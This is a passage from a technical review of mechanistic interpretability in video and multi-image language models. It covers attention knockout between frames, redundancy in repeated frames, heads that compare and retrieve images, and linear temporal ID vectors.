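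Most of the saving comes from switching off the links between frames in 22 of the smaller LLaVA-NeXT's 32 layers. Eight frames form 28 pairs, and each pair has 144 × 144 links, so every layer has 580,608 links between frames. Switching them off in 22 layers accounts for 12.8 million of the 14.9 million links removed. The other ten layers keep all of their links between frames. The result narrows the search to certain layers, but it doesn't identify which links carry the answer, and it leaves far more links in place than the sparse-attention methods for long text do.

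The pruned models were also tested only on multiple-choice questions. When a question has no answer options, the last position takes information directly from the video, so the same pruning would probably harm open-ended descriptions more.

### What repeated frames can hide

Knockout shows whether the answer depends on a route between two groups of tokens in certain layers, provided that the intervention does no other damage. It doesn't show what information passes along that route. The drop in the answer's probability could be the same whether the question tokens receive "the jacket is on at the end", "the arms move upwards" or a vector that no short phrase describes.

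A route may also appear unimportant even though the model uses the information it carries. Suppose a red cup stands on the table in all eight frames and someone asks what colour it is. Stopping the question tokens from attending to frame 3 does not change the answer, because frame 4 shows the same cup. A researcher who blocked the frames one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered. Blocking all eight would show that the answer depends on the frames, but not which one the model normally uses. The backup heads in GPT-2 small cause the same problem, but in a video the redundancy is already in the input.

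Kim and colleagues mostly treated all frames as one group, which avoids the mistake but leaves individual frames unexplained. They also tested VideoLLaMA3 on LongVideoBench with 8 frames (1,152 tokens) and 24 frames (3,456 tokens). The important layers stayed much the same, but blocking attention between frames or from the video to the question had less effect than on the short-video tasks. They suggest this is because long videos contain many uninformative frames and the questions describe more of the scene. Repeated evidence could produce the same result. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing an important event in one, two or four of 24 frames.

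### Heads that compare or find images

Two studies that used several still images as input have analyzed models at a finer level than whole token groups. *Seen but Unsaid* (Zhang, 2026) looked for the heads that compare two pictures. One picture contains a marked shape or point, and the other contains four candidates, one of which matches it. The image encoder processes each picture separately, so the comparison has to happen in the language model, as it does between frames in LLaVA-NeXT.

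In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, Zhang selected the 32 heads in which the candidates attended most strongly to their counterparts in the first picture. Blocking this attention lowered accuracy on exact copies of shapes by 17.4 points. But for 49% of the questions, it also pushed the size of the model's internal vectors outside the normal range. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points. The plain knockout in the video experiments could cause similar side effects.

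Zhang therefore kept the total attention to the first picture constant and either spread it evenly over the picture or shuffled it. These are the results for Qwen3-VL:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Loss when spread evenly | Loss when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical shapes | 41.2% | 17.2 points | 18.2 points |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 76.2% | 32.2 points | 31.8 points |
| Same part of two different objects | 46.6% | 2.2 points | 3.2 points |

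On identical shapes, accuracy fell to about the 25% expected from guessing, and it fell just as much on questions where the vectors stayed within their normal range. With comparison sets of other heads, accuracy fell by at most 3.6 points. This is better evidence than blocking alone that these heads carry the comparison. These heads hardly mattered for the third task, perhaps because the model does not yet compare such parts well.

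Training only these heads' queries and keys raised accuracy on the third task from 43.0% to 71.2% on a separate set of questions. However, training random heads in the same layers raised it to 67.7%, so most of the improvement did not depend on choosing the right heads.

A video question may also require the model to find the one relevant frame among many. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied the equivalent problem with separate photographs in four models. They ranked the attention heads by how often each attended most to the relevant photograph, and again by how well a small trained network could identify that photograph from the head's output. The two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads.

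Given ten photographs and a question such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?", a single head attended most to the right photograph 79 to 84% of the time. To test which heads the models relied on to answer, Park and colleagues disabled up to 30 at a time, with 2 to 50 photographs in the input. Disabling heads that ranked highly for both accurate attention and informative output had the most consistent effect. Disabling heads with an informative output but less accurate attention had little more effect than disabling random ones. With 50 photographs, the models were close to guessing even before any heads were disabled, so the test provides little evidence about very long inputs.

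Video frames may need different treatment from unrelated pictures. *More Images, More Problems?* (2026) reports that letting image tokens attend only within their own image was effective. The same restriction made the video model confuse standing up with sitting down. This restriction may help when a user asks about one of several pictures, but a model has to connect frames to answer a question about their order.

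### A marker for time

For video itself, the most specific evidence concerns a direction in the model's vectors. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, propose that the model attaches a "temporal ID" to the word for an object, much like the binding IDs that mark pairs in a list. They made eight-frame videos of rendered objects that appeared at different times. If $\phi(o,k)$ is the vector at the word for object $o$ when it appears at time $k$, the ID is

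$$\Delta(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[\phi(o_n,k)-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k'=1}^{m}\phi(o_n,k')\right]$$

where $N$ is the number of objects and $m$ the number of times. Subtracting each object's average removes what the model represents about the object itself, and averaging over objects leaves what they share at time $k$.

The researchers then added these IDs to object words in questions about real videos. In LLaVA-Video, later IDs moved the answer towards "after" and earlier ones towards "before". This shows that the IDs affect the answer, but the video results cover only simple questions and appear only as graphs. There is more evidence for the corresponding markers of place in still images. Across 11 models, changing an object's marker reversed the preference between left and right in a median of about 64% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same size.

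The finding that a vector can carry "late in the video" does not show which heads compare the frames and write that information into it. A brief search of preprints up to late 2026 found no circuit of heads or features for a video language model, though it did not cover long visual documents or audio-only models. A natural next step would be to apply the attention-preserving test from the two-picture study to individual heads in layers 6 to 15 of LLaVA-NeXT and check whether disrupting them also removes the temporal marker.
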